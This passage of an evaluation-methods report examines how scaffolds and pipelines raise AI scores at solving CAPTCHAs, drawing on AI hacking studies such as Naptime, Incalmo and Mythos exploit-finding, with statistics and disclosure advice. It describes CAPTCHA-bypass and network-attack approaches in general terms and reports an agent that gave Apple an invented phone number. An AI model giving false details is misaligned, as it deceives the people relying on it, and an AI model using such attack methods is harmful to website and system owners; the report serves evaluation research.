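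By this test, skills can be native to different degrees. The system that Wu, Xue and colleagues built for *MCA-Bench* is near the less native end, because it relies on separate add-ons and has none to load for a new type of puzzle. ReCAP is somewhere in the middle, because it uses one set of weights for all its puzzles and some of the skill transfers.

Training also makes the skill easy to pass on. Anyone can download the smaller model, ReCAP-Agent's *ReCAP-8B-Instruct*, from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though it is listed there as released for research only. As with a published pipeline, whoever downloads it benefits from the engineering without doing any, and they can use the model for other computer tasks too. After training, the 32B version did about as well as before on most tests of general computer use, but smaller versions lost more ability. One 8B version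 dropped from 92% to 80% on a test of finding the right item on a screen.

The distinction will be harder to apply to commercial models. Chen and colleagues have also published their training data, and companies that want their agents to finish bookings have a reason to use something like it. If a future model does well on sliders in a minimal loop, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its vision improved in general or it was trained on a hundred thousand sliders. They can still test it on puzzles that it could not have been trained on.

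### A pipeline that learns as it works

The pipelines discussed so far are fixed, so they become outdated as new puzzles appear. Salman and Bicakci's solver, published in September 2026, keeps changing because its general model continues to train its fast detector.

The test used three kinds of object that the detector did not know. A grid of nine photographs typically contains three to five pictures of the target. After training on five pictures of taxis, roughly one puzzle's worth, the detector recognised 86% of the taxis it had not seen, and after ten pictures it recognised 96%. For tractors, it reached 88% after fifteen pictures. For boats, it reached only about 48%, probably because rowing boats look so different from yachts and it had only six pictures to learn from. The percentages are averages over ten trials, but they are rough because each trial tested the detector on just five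 pictures.

Learning a new object also made the detector less accurate on the objects it already knew. Its accuracy on those fell from 83.1% to 76.3% after five pictures of taxis, or to 65.9% after five pictures of boats. Salman and Bicakci added each object separately to the original detector, so their results do not show how a solver would perform after learning twenty new objects in a row.

In another experiment, they simulated a website that alters its pictures specifically to fool the detector. The detector's accuracy dropped from 83% to zero, but the general model's dropped only from 78.7% to 75.0%. After training on nearly 11,000 altered pictures labeled by the general model, the detector recovered to 65%. They then simulated a year in which the website changed its alterations every month. Each change hurt the solver, but retraining brought it back to between 60% and 64% on average.

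An evaluator would report that the defence worked if they tested this solver the day after a change, but that it had failed if they tested after the retraining. For a solver that learns, evaluators should therefore report both its score on new puzzles and how many puzzles it had to see before it recovered.

The detector can only learn what the general model can already do. On sixteen-square grids, the general model located objects less precisely than a trained detector, so Salman and Bicakci did not use it as a teacher there. They also did not test a change in the puzzle's rules. If a website replaced photo grids with Gobang, the detector would have nothing useful to recognise.

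This kind of pipeline may outlast the next model because its detector is much faster, taking about 4 milliseconds per picture compared with 225 for the general model. Even if a future model solved every photo grid unaided, an attacker with millions of puzzles to solve would still have a reason to use something faster for the routine ones. The pipeline would also improve along with the general model, since a better model would be a better teacher.

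### Puzzles generated to resist solvers

Defenders can also automate puzzle-making. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* proposes 27 families of puzzle, and for 25 of them a script can generate unlimited new puzzles with known answers, so a solver can't succeed by memorising old ones. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9% of the puzzles. Its score in each family is a multiple of 20%, which suggests five puzzles per family and eight successes in 135. The total cost was $3,122, so each success would have cost about $390.

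These results show that the general agents of early 2026 could not solve such puzzles at a reasonable price. They are weak evidence about pipelines or trained models, because *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* tested neither. Every solver was a commercial model in a general framework.

Some of the failures look fixable by engineering. In one case the agent had to solve a jigsaw by dragging pieces, but it pressed "submit" at the sixth step without dragging any. A designer could correct that with a single rule. Training might also work, given that ReCAP's 32B model went from 14% to 100% on its generated sliders. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* concludes that extra effort doesn't help, because agents' success on these families had almost no correlation with how many steps they took or how long they reasoned. But almost all of the scores are zero or close to it, so success varies too little to correlate much with anything.

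A generator that labels its own puzzles can also help the attacker. Chen and colleagues and Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their solvers with such software. Anyone who obtained the scripts behind *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, or wrote similar ones after studying the puzzles, would have unlimited labelled training data. Generation protects a website against solvers that memorise individual puzzles, but a solver can still learn the family. To stay ahead of such solvers, the website would have to keep inventing new families, and so far people design those.

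### A test across several model releases

No experiment has yet followed the same pipelines through several generations of models on both old and new puzzles. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Old puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Older model in a minimal loop | 30% | 32% |
| Older model in the pipeline | 60% | 42% |
| Newer model in a minimal loop | 55% | 56% |
| Newer model in the pipeline | 65% | 58% |

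With the older model, the pipeline adds 30 points on the old puzzles and 10 on the new ones, so a third of the gain carries over. On the old puzzles, the newer model alone does nearly as well as the older model with the pipeline, so the pipeline result was a roughly accurate early warning of what the newer model could do. On the new puzzles, the newer model alone does far better than the older model with the pipeline, and an evaluator who had used the pipeline's 42% as a forecast would have underestimated it.

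For a real version of this table to be meaningful, the older model should have downloadable weights, so that nobody can change or withdraw it between tests. People who have not seen the pipelines should design the new puzzles and keep them private until the test. Open CaptchaWorld, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, could supply the old puzzles, but it has been public since 2025, so a newer model may have trained on it.

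Evaluators should run each pipeline twice on the new puzzles, once unchanged and once after a fixed amount of adaptation, such as one day of a programmer's time. The difference between Halligan's two reruns suggests that adaptation could matter as much as the choice of model. A solver that learns should start from the same saved state in every round, and evaluators should record its score after 10, 100 and 1,000 puzzles.

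When comparing solvers, the number of puzzle types matters more than the number of puzzles, so adding a hundred more slider puzzles would hardly improve the estimate. If the gap between two solvers varies across types as much as it does for Halligan and Gemini 3 Flash, measuring their average gap to within 10 points takes nearly 40 types, and to within 5 points about 150.

To test the early-warning idea directly, evaluators would have to list the puzzle types on which a pipeline helps the current model most before a new model came out. If pipeline gains predict the next model's gains, the new model should improve more on those types than on others that were equally hard for the old model without the pipeline. If it improves just as much on puzzles where the pipeline never helped, a general trend in model scores would have been as good a forecast and much easier to obtain.

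## What evaluations of other cyberattacks show

The closest thing to a test across several model releases comes from hacking research, where evaluators also disagree about how scaffolding should count. They ask a model to break into simulated networks or find flaws in software. Some of their comparisons are better controlled than those on CAPTCHAs, and in one case researchers tested a later model on the same simulated networks.

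Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) sort existing scaffolds by complexity in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. The simplest only pass commands to a computer and results back to the model, much like a minimal agent loop. The most complex combine many tools, several models and sometimes human feedback. But their main concern is how useful scores are to defenders. They argue that a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle doesn't help a company decide what to buy or change. They propose measuring how much AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack, especially the stages that are slow or expensive for people.

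To find those stages, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, allowing up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11 (22%), including six of the ten easiest and one of the twelve hardest. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection, but only 6.25% on those about exploiting vulnerabilities. That difference is more useful to a defender than the overall score.

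Many of the failures were mundane mistakes, such as using the wrong options in a command, inventing parameters, or repeatedly trying small variations of something that had already failed. A better scaffold could prevent some of these errors, so 22% probably underestimates what a determined team could have achieved with the same model.

### Low scores that a second team raised

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests for language models, and concluded that no model did very well. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. Each model received a whole program and had to reply with an input that would break it, without first writing out its reasoning or running the program. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model write out its reasoning and gave it a code browser, a debugger, a way to run short scripts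 and an automatic check of its answers. With it, the top score (out of 1.00) rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the scaffold, because the old scores came from single attempts and the new ones from up to 20. The 0.24 also belongs to a different model, since GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 on those tests. Glazunov and Brand ran the plain prompt repeatedly as well, which allows a fairer comparison for GPT-4 Turbo:

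| Tests | Attempts | Plain prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, revised | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory corruption, revised | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

(The revised tests leave out an accidental shortcut that had made some of the problems too easy.)

On the buffer-overflow tests, extra attempts explain little of the gain. The plain prompt earned only partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected it to level off at about 0.50 however often they repeated it. On the memory-corruption tests, the scaffold adds 6 points to a single attempt but 23 points when the model has 20 attempts, so most of the benefit comes from combining the scaffold with repeated attempts. Sun and colleagues lacked this kind of control for separating the effects of scaffolding and extra attempts in CaptchaAgent.

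Naptime barely helped a weaker model. With 20 attempts at the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the plain prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime. Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability, raised its score to as much as 0.72, a larger gain than the tools gave it.

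A few months later, a simple agent beat a much more elaborate one on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level "capture the flag" challenges in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. EnIGMA, a system with specially built interactive tools, had solved 72 of the 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, describes the simpler agent, which thought before each action, made a plan partway through, and solved 81 of 85 challenges.

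The two results aren't directly comparable, because Turtayev and colleagues gave their agent five attempts at each challenge and left out 15 challenges, most of which needed web pages that were no longer available. Even if all 15 count as failures, the simple agent solved 81 of 100. Memory may have helped a little, since the agent solved nine challenges when told to submit answers without doing any work. It solved seven of those in only a turn or two, which suggests that they were easy to guess.

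Scaffolding did make a difference. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 challenges within ten attempts in the benchmark's original loop, and 79 within five attempts in the Palisade agent, with no other model involved. The original loop cut the output of each command to 500 characters and showed the model only its last five actions. Turtayev and colleagues showed it much more, installed the programs it kept trying to use, and let it reason before acting. These changes were simple, and a more elaborate strategy that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better. METR found much the same with commercial coding agents.

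Removing any one of these improvements reduced the number of challenges the agent solved by two to eight, but these small losses are hard to interpret. An agent with five attempts can make up for a missing component on a later try, and a 95% success rate leaves little room to measure what each component contributes.

Twice in one year, outsiders scored much higher on a test than the people who first ran it. In Meta's case, they achieved some of that improvement with the same model. A low score from a single team is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, even when the loop around the model looks simple and neutral.

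### One toolkit, with and without

Incalmo is the hacking equivalent of an engineered pipeline. The model chooses among five general tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, and prepared software carries out the chosen task. Other components record what the attack has found so far.

In the first tests, which Anthropic ran with Carnegie Mellon University, six models attacked ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Using Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained anything, a single file. Anthropic notes that nobody was defending the networks and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind.

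In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 networks, comparing Incalmo with the best alternative they had found, a plain command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. They ran each version five times per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per trial.

| Claude Sonnet 4, 40 networks | With Incalmo | With a command line |
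|---|---|---|
| Reached a target in at least one trial | 37 | 3 |
| Reached a target in all five trials | 28 | 0 |
| Reached every target, over all trials | 9 | 0 |

This comparison is properly matched, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. By the most lenient measure, the difference is 85 percentage points, more than the CAPTCHA-X agent added to o3.

Singer and colleagues also tried to find where the gain came from, using ten of the networks. When they replaced the five general tasks with 19 smaller ones, the model and nine others failed on all ten networks. Without access to the records, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In a test on three networks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed on all of them when it had to carry out all five tasks itself, but could still succeed when it had to carry out only one, depending on the task.

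So the prepared software supplied most of the skill needed to carry out the attack. The choice of model mattered less, since each of the ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. But planning also mattered. Caldera, an older tool with more than 1,000 prepared actions and no language model, made almost no progress. It differs from Incalmo in more than its planner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, but the result contrasts with the Bern rotation puzzle, where the script did best on its own.

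Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only standard, freely available tools. One of the networks imitates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, and results from several models are available for it:

| Model | Standard tools only | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gave up before finding the target machines | Copied data from all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Copied one file | Copied data from all 48 databases |
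| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Succeeded in 2 of 5 trials | |

Anthropic attributes the change to technical knowledge. Sonnet 3.5 could plan the attack when software handled the technical details, but could not supply them itself. Sonnet 4.5 recognised a well-known flaw and, from memory, wrote the code to exploit it. Schneier (2026) wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* that models were improving at this faster than he had expected.

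In this case, results with a pipeline showed about a year early what a later model would do without it, but only for some of the networks. Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks that Anthropic tested. Two successes in five trials are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Someone who had used the Incalmo results to forecast the next models' unaided ability would have overestimated how much models could do alone and how soon.

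Newer models have since done better on other tasks. In an earlier study at RAND, a research institute, people with AI assistants from 2025 almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code with two Claude 4.6 models, and it solved every one in under an hour. The later study used newer models, and a person no longer relayed steps between the model and the computer.

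### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

The argument about scaffolds became public in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. This restriction would make little sense if cheap models in a good system could find the same flaws.

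Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". His company, AISLE, sells a system for finding and fixing software flaws. He gave eight mostly small models the code that contained Anthropic's best-known example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight found it. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, one model worked out the whole problem and another worked out part of it.

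Fort gave the small models the faulty function, cut out of its file, and explained which values came from the network. For the OpenBSD flaw, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out, the prompt also specified which kind of arithmetic to think about. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an independent search.

A reader then asked how the models would judge the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six of them three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, so a warning was only one and a half times as likely on the faulty code. Semgrep, another security company, makes the general point in *Mythos* that finding a known flaw means little unless the rate of false alarms is also known.

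Fort replied by building a scaffold. *System Over Model* describes a scanner that has a small model summarise a file, search it for flaws, and then review its own findings several times. It received the entire 1,653-line FreeBSD file. Among the three models that had also been in the earlier test, false alarms about this flaw fell from four in nine runs to one, while detections fell from nine to six. These are very small numbers, but the trade-off is plausible, since a sceptical review will also discard some real findings.

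But Fort already knew this file contained the flaw. He next ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without telling it where to look. After reviewing its own findings, the scanner kept hundreds. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and several were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All the scans and tests cost under $100 in total. This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws in a large system, although Fort and the coding assistants did part of the work, and he doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were false.

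When other companies tried to repeat the Mythos findings, whether the same model found the same flaw depended on who had set up the search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that received the right file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, none of them identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw in eight tries each. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, however, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD one.

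The strongest argument for Mythos is its ability to turn flaws that have already been found into complete working attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say this ability worried them most. Fort only asked his models to describe such attacks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build them, Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in one or two.

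Results on real software don't settle which side is right, and nearly everyone who has published a comparison sells one of the products compared. Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, but found only one minor flaw in cURL, a small and heavily checked program. Outside firms confirmed 90.8% of the 1,900 Mythos findings they reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, but another 21,119 had not yet been reviewed. AISLE credits itself and Anthropic with three published FreeBSD flaws each in the same release cycle, as Fort later wrote.

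Dividing the work into stages resolves much of the disagreement. Small models can recognise a simple flaw in a short piece of code, but they need a system around them to search millions of lines and discard false alarms. The evidence so far suggests that building the attack takes a stronger model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who also divided their work, splitting the operation into small tasks for a model.

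### What carries over to CAPTCHAs

Fort's first test has a close parallel in CAPTCHA research. An evaluator who crops the puzzle out of the page before sending it to a model has already located it, a step Claude Mythos 5 had to do for itself at PyPI. A score on cropped puzzles is an upper bound in the same sense as Fort's result, at least for an agent that would use the same model in the same way on a live page.

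The proposal to measure costs stage by stage also applies to CAPTCHAs, since a CAPTCHA is usually one stage of a longer attack. Anyone who can pay a solving service can get past it cheaply, but it may be the hardest stage for an agent working alone.

Incalmo's large gain is a poor guide to what a CAPTCHA pipeline can add, because its attacks are much longer. Attacks on the 40 networks take between 5 and 104 tasks each. Suppose a scaffold raises the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 99%, and every step has to succeed. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing rises from 8% to 61%. Over five steps, which is closer to a CAPTCHA, it rises from 77% to 95%. Keeping records also matters less when the whole task fits on one screen. CAPTCHA pipelines gain more by improving individual steps that models do badly, such as judging which way an object faces.

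Mistakes also have different consequences. A false report of a software flaw wastes an expert's time, so a system that produces thousands of them can be worthless even if some are right. A wrong CAPTCHA answer sets the attacker back a few seconds and perhaps a cent, and the attacker learns at once that it was wrong. This favours cheap solvers that fail often. However, Naptime could check each answer privately any number of times, whereas a CAPTCHA solver can check an answer only by submitting it, and the service can block a visitor after repeated failures.

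Models also may not catch up with CAPTCHA pipelines the way Sonnet 4.5 partly caught up with Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded by recalling a famous flaw that people had written about for years. Better recall would not help with CAPTCHAs, because a website can generate a puzzle that nobody has described, and solving it may depend on placing a click within a few pixels.

CAPTCHA experiments are much cheaper than hacking experiments. Singer and colleagues estimated that testing nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. At Halligan's reported cost and speed, the same number of CAPTCHA attempts (18,000) would cost about $430 and take less than five days on a single machine. Hacking evaluators therefore have a good reason to draw conclusions from only five trials, but this reason doesn't justify testing CAPTCHA solvers on only 20 puzzles.

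## What an evaluation should measure and report

CAPTCHA tests are cheap enough that evaluators can design each one for the decision it will inform. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to settle why they are testing before they choose a benchmark, because the purpose affects everything from the choice of tasks to the scoring. The advice covers tests of language models in general, but it is especially relevant to CAPTCHAs because people with different purposes have often quoted the same number.

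### Matching the score to the decision

| Who needs the number | What they have to decide | What to measure | A number that would mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website's owner | Which CAPTCHA to use, if any | How often the best attack within the threat model passes the whole human-verification check, and how often people pass it | One model's score on saved puzzles |
| An AI developer | Whether to release a model, and with what safeguards | The native score, and the best score with any scaffold that the attackers in its risk scenario could obtain | The native score alone |
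| A researcher | Which of several models is better | Every model's score in one fixed, published loop, on the same puzzles | The best score anyone has published for each model |
| A forecaster | What models will soon do unaided | The pipeline gain on the same puzzles, over several model releases | One pipeline's score today |

The website's owner needs the human pass rate because a CAPTCHA that stops every bot may also drive away customers. The developer needs both the native score, which helps predict what an agent might do when it happens to meet a CAPTCHA, and the higher score, which helps predict what somebody could do if they deliberately used the model to attack one.

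Comparisons between models are most likely to go wrong when the scores come from different scaffolds. An example from September 2026 involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% in a minimal scaffold, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, in a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long conversations.

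TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the minimal scaffold. Those scores differ by 92 points, but when both models use the minimal scaffold, the difference is 55 points.

OpenAI had already objected to the minimal scaffold. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol did far better once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. This is a good reason not to treat a model's score with the minimal scaffold as the limit of what it can do, but a weaker reason to stop using that scaffold for comparisons, since another company's model would not have the same features.

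ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately and labels each result, and CAPTCHA benchmarks could easily do the same. They could also test each model in two or three fixed loops, because the HLL results in three frameworks suggest that even a general loop may suit one model better than another.

The choice of scaffold can change what a researcher learns about a model's other settings. In the minimal scaffold, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. In the other scaffold, its scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. Someone who saw only the second set of results might conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters, although scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show.

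### The minimum test

Anyone who reports a new CAPTCHA pipeline should run the same backbone on the same puzzles in at least four set-ups:

1. a minimal agent loop;
2. that loop with general tools;
3. the minimal loop repeated until it has used as much computation as the pipeline, with a vote on the answer before submission;
4. the full pipeline.

The repeated loop separates the effect of the engineering from the effect of extra computation. The loop with general tools represents the many agents that can run code or read a page but have no CAPTCHA software. The developers should also remove the pipeline's main components one at a time to find any that contribute nothing.

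An evaluation should test the pipeline with at least one current frontier model, because a pipeline can help one model far more than another, as the CAPTCHA-X agent did.

Evaluators have to keep some families of puzzle hidden from the scaffold's designers until the final test. The Decoder reports an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The International Network calls tuning a system on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score.

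This random split would not be enough for CAPTCHAs, because it would put sliders in both sets. The evaluator should hold back whole families of puzzles instead. The number held back also matters more than the percentage, as the network notes. If a benchmark has ten families, holding back 20% means testing on only two, which is too few to say much about new puzzles in general.

People should attempt the same puzzles as the AI, on the same pages, with the same time limit and number of attempts. Their results also help find faulty puzzles. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer-service benchmark whose answer key contained errors that made agents look overconfident when they were right. If most people give the same "wrong" answer to a CAPTCHA, the answer key is probably wrong.

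The evaluator should also fix the scoring rule before the test. In Gringras's safety experiments, using simple keyword matching to detect refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For a CAPTCHA, the evaluator must similarly decide whether to accept a nearly correct answer. reCAPTCHA seems to tolerate small errors, so an offline test that demands exact answers may underestimate an attack on it.

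A small trial run is worth doing before any of this. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two such runs that exposed several problems before the main experiment. A trial run of a CAPTCHA test would catch a model that never presses "submit".

### How precise a success rate is

If a solver succeeds on a proportion p of n puzzles, the *standard error* of that proportion is

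SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

It measures how much the result would typically vary if someone repeated the test with fresh puzzles of the same kind. A solver that gets 47% of 225 puzzles right, which is close to CaptchaAgent's best reported score, has a standard error of

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 225) ≈ 0.033

or about 3.3 percentage points. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 40% to 54%, and a range calculated this way contains the true rate in roughly 95% of tests. With 20 puzzles, the standard error would be 11 points. Halving it always takes four times as many puzzles.

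The formula is useless when a solver never succeeds, because it gives a standard error of zero. By a common rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/n after n straight failures. For 225 puzzles, that is 1.3%. A website that wants to show that a bot succeeds less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 failures in a row.

Repeating the same puzzles reduces the standard error less than adding new ones. Three runs of 225 puzzles produce 675 attempts, for which the formula would give a standard error of 1.9 points. But if the solver gets the same puzzles right every time, the extra runs add no information and the standard error is still 3.3. To account for this, Starace draws questions at random from the results 5,000 times, keeping all three attempts at a question together, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of those scores gives the margin of error.

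Repeated runs are still useful for showing whether an agent fails consistently. The Princeton researchers, who run every task five times, point out that two agents may have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. A website could stop the first kind of CAPTCHA solver by using more of the puzzles it cannot solve.

The standard error is larger when estimating how a solver would do on new families. Suppose its success rates vary across families with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is realistic given how uneven Halligan's results were. With 225 puzzles spread over 20 families, the standard error of its average is then about 7 points, twice the figure from the simple formula. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested a more general method on 22 language models. The method estimates how hard each benchmark item is and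 how a model would do beyond the benchmark's own items.

### What to disclose

Readers can't judge a score unless they know what produced it. A report on a CAPTCHA solver should state:

- every model and detector that the system called, with exact versions and any training on CAPTCHAs;
- the rules, prompts and tools written for particular puzzles, described in general terms;
- the page data that the system could read, such as screenshots, text, code or file names;
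- the number of attempts, what happened after a wrong answer, and how the evaluator scored answers;
- the time and cost per attempt, including failed ones;
- the hours people spent building the system and adapting it to these puzzles;
- the dates of the tests and the version of each puzzle;
- whether the system faced saved pictures, a simulated page or a live service, and whether a person helped.

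Wang and colleagues already do part of this well by listing a dated version of every model and reporting time and cost alongside accuracy. Engineering hours are easier to leave out, but without them no one can calculate how many successes an attacker would need to recover the cost of a pipeline.

An evaluation should report a breakdown of its costs as well as the total. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent the rest checking over ten days whether Apple had approved the app. A reader who saw only the total would greatly overestimate the cost of a second app.

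The experiment by Kapoor and colleagues also shows why a report has to mention human help. They told the agent that it could freely hand CAPTCHAs to a person. This was sensible, because they were studying whether an agent could publish an app, not whether it could solve CAPTCHAs. But their result is not evidence that an agent could get past a sign-up page alone. They recommend recording when, why and how people step in, and publishing the logs. In their own logs, they found that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number, which they could not have learned just from seeing that it had published the app.

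Official guidance covers some of these topics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that deals with choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. According to the Princeton comment, the draft recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The International Network's guidance builds on this draft but mostly leaves out agents and refers readers elsewhere for advice on designing scaffolds, so evaluators of CAPTCHA pipelines have to adapt general rules.

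### Papers about models that are no longer current

The dates matter because academic papers often test models when stronger ones are already available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, mostly by automatically reading abstracts. For 12,668 of these papers, they could place the models on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the strongest one available at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

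The size of this gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave the date of the evaluation. For the others, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. The median gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index. The typical paper did test an outdated model, but perhaps one that was behind by much less than the headline figure.

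They also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. This can give false reassurance about CAPTCHAs, because a paper may conclude that AI cannot solve a puzzle when only last year's models failed to solve it.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that includes the evaluation date, tools and scaffolding. They would have journals reject a paper outright if it fails any of three items: the exact model version, a description of how advanced the model is, and whether its reasoning mode was on. Leaving scaffolding out of those three may be reasonable for a test of medical questions, but it should be among them for CAPTCHA tests, because a CAPTCHA score is almost impossible to interpret without a description of the scaffold.

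### A sample report

Suppose a team has built a pipeline and tested it in early November 2026. The backbone is a frontier model released that September, and the pipeline also uses a detector that the team trained on 6,000 labelled pictures. The system sees screenshots but no page code and gets one attempt at each puzzle. The team spent 150 hours building it, tuned it on 20 families of puzzle and kept ten other families back. All of these details and results are invented:

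| Set-up | Familiar families (400 puzzles) | Held-out families (200 puzzles) | Cost per attempt | What the row helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal loop | 52% | 50% | 3 cents | How does the model compare with others in this loop? |
| Loop with general tools | 58% | 55% | 4 cents | What could an agent with these tools do if it met such a puzzle during another task? |
| Repeated loop with a vote | 57% | 54% | 12 cents | How much does extra computation achieve without CAPTCHA engineering? |
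| Full pipeline | 76% | 60% | 12 cents | What could someone who has the pipeline do against the visible puzzle? |
| Pipeline without its detector | 62% | 59% | 11 cents | How much does the pipeline depend on the detector? |
| Full pipeline against a whole check (200 sessions) | 30% | not tested | 12 cents | Does this check stop this attack? |
| People on the same pages | 93% | 92% | | Are the puzzles fair, and how many visitors would fail? |

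The scores' margins of error are up to 5 points on the familiar families and up to 7 on the others. To test a whole check, the team installed a commercial product on its own website and gave the pipeline one puzzle per session.

On familiar puzzles, the pipeline gains 24 points. Extra computation accounts for at most about five of those points, so the engineering clearly helped. On held-out puzzles, the pipeline beats the repeated loop by only 6 points. If the two disagree on 30% of the puzzles, that difference has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points and could be due to chance, so the team may not claim that its engineering helps with new kinds of CAPTCHA. The detector is a likely reason for the smaller gain on held-out puzzles, since removing it lowers the score by 14 points on familiar puzzles and by only one point on held-out ones.

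The researcher ranking models can use the 52% and the 50%, but only alongside other models' scores in the same loop. A developer would report those figures together with the 76%, provided the attackers in its risk scenario could obtain the pipeline. The forecaster can't conclude much yet, but if the next model scores about 75% in the minimal loop, the pipeline's 76% will have been an accurate forecast, at least for familiar puzzles.

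For the website's owner, the most important figure is the 30% success rate. This is six times the most lenient threshold in the security literature, so the check does not stop this attack. But each success costs 40 cents, far more than human solving services charge for a puzzle, so a ticket tout would have little reason to use the attack. The owner might worry more about AI agents acting alone. The report has no result for them because the team never ran the loop with general tools against the whole check.

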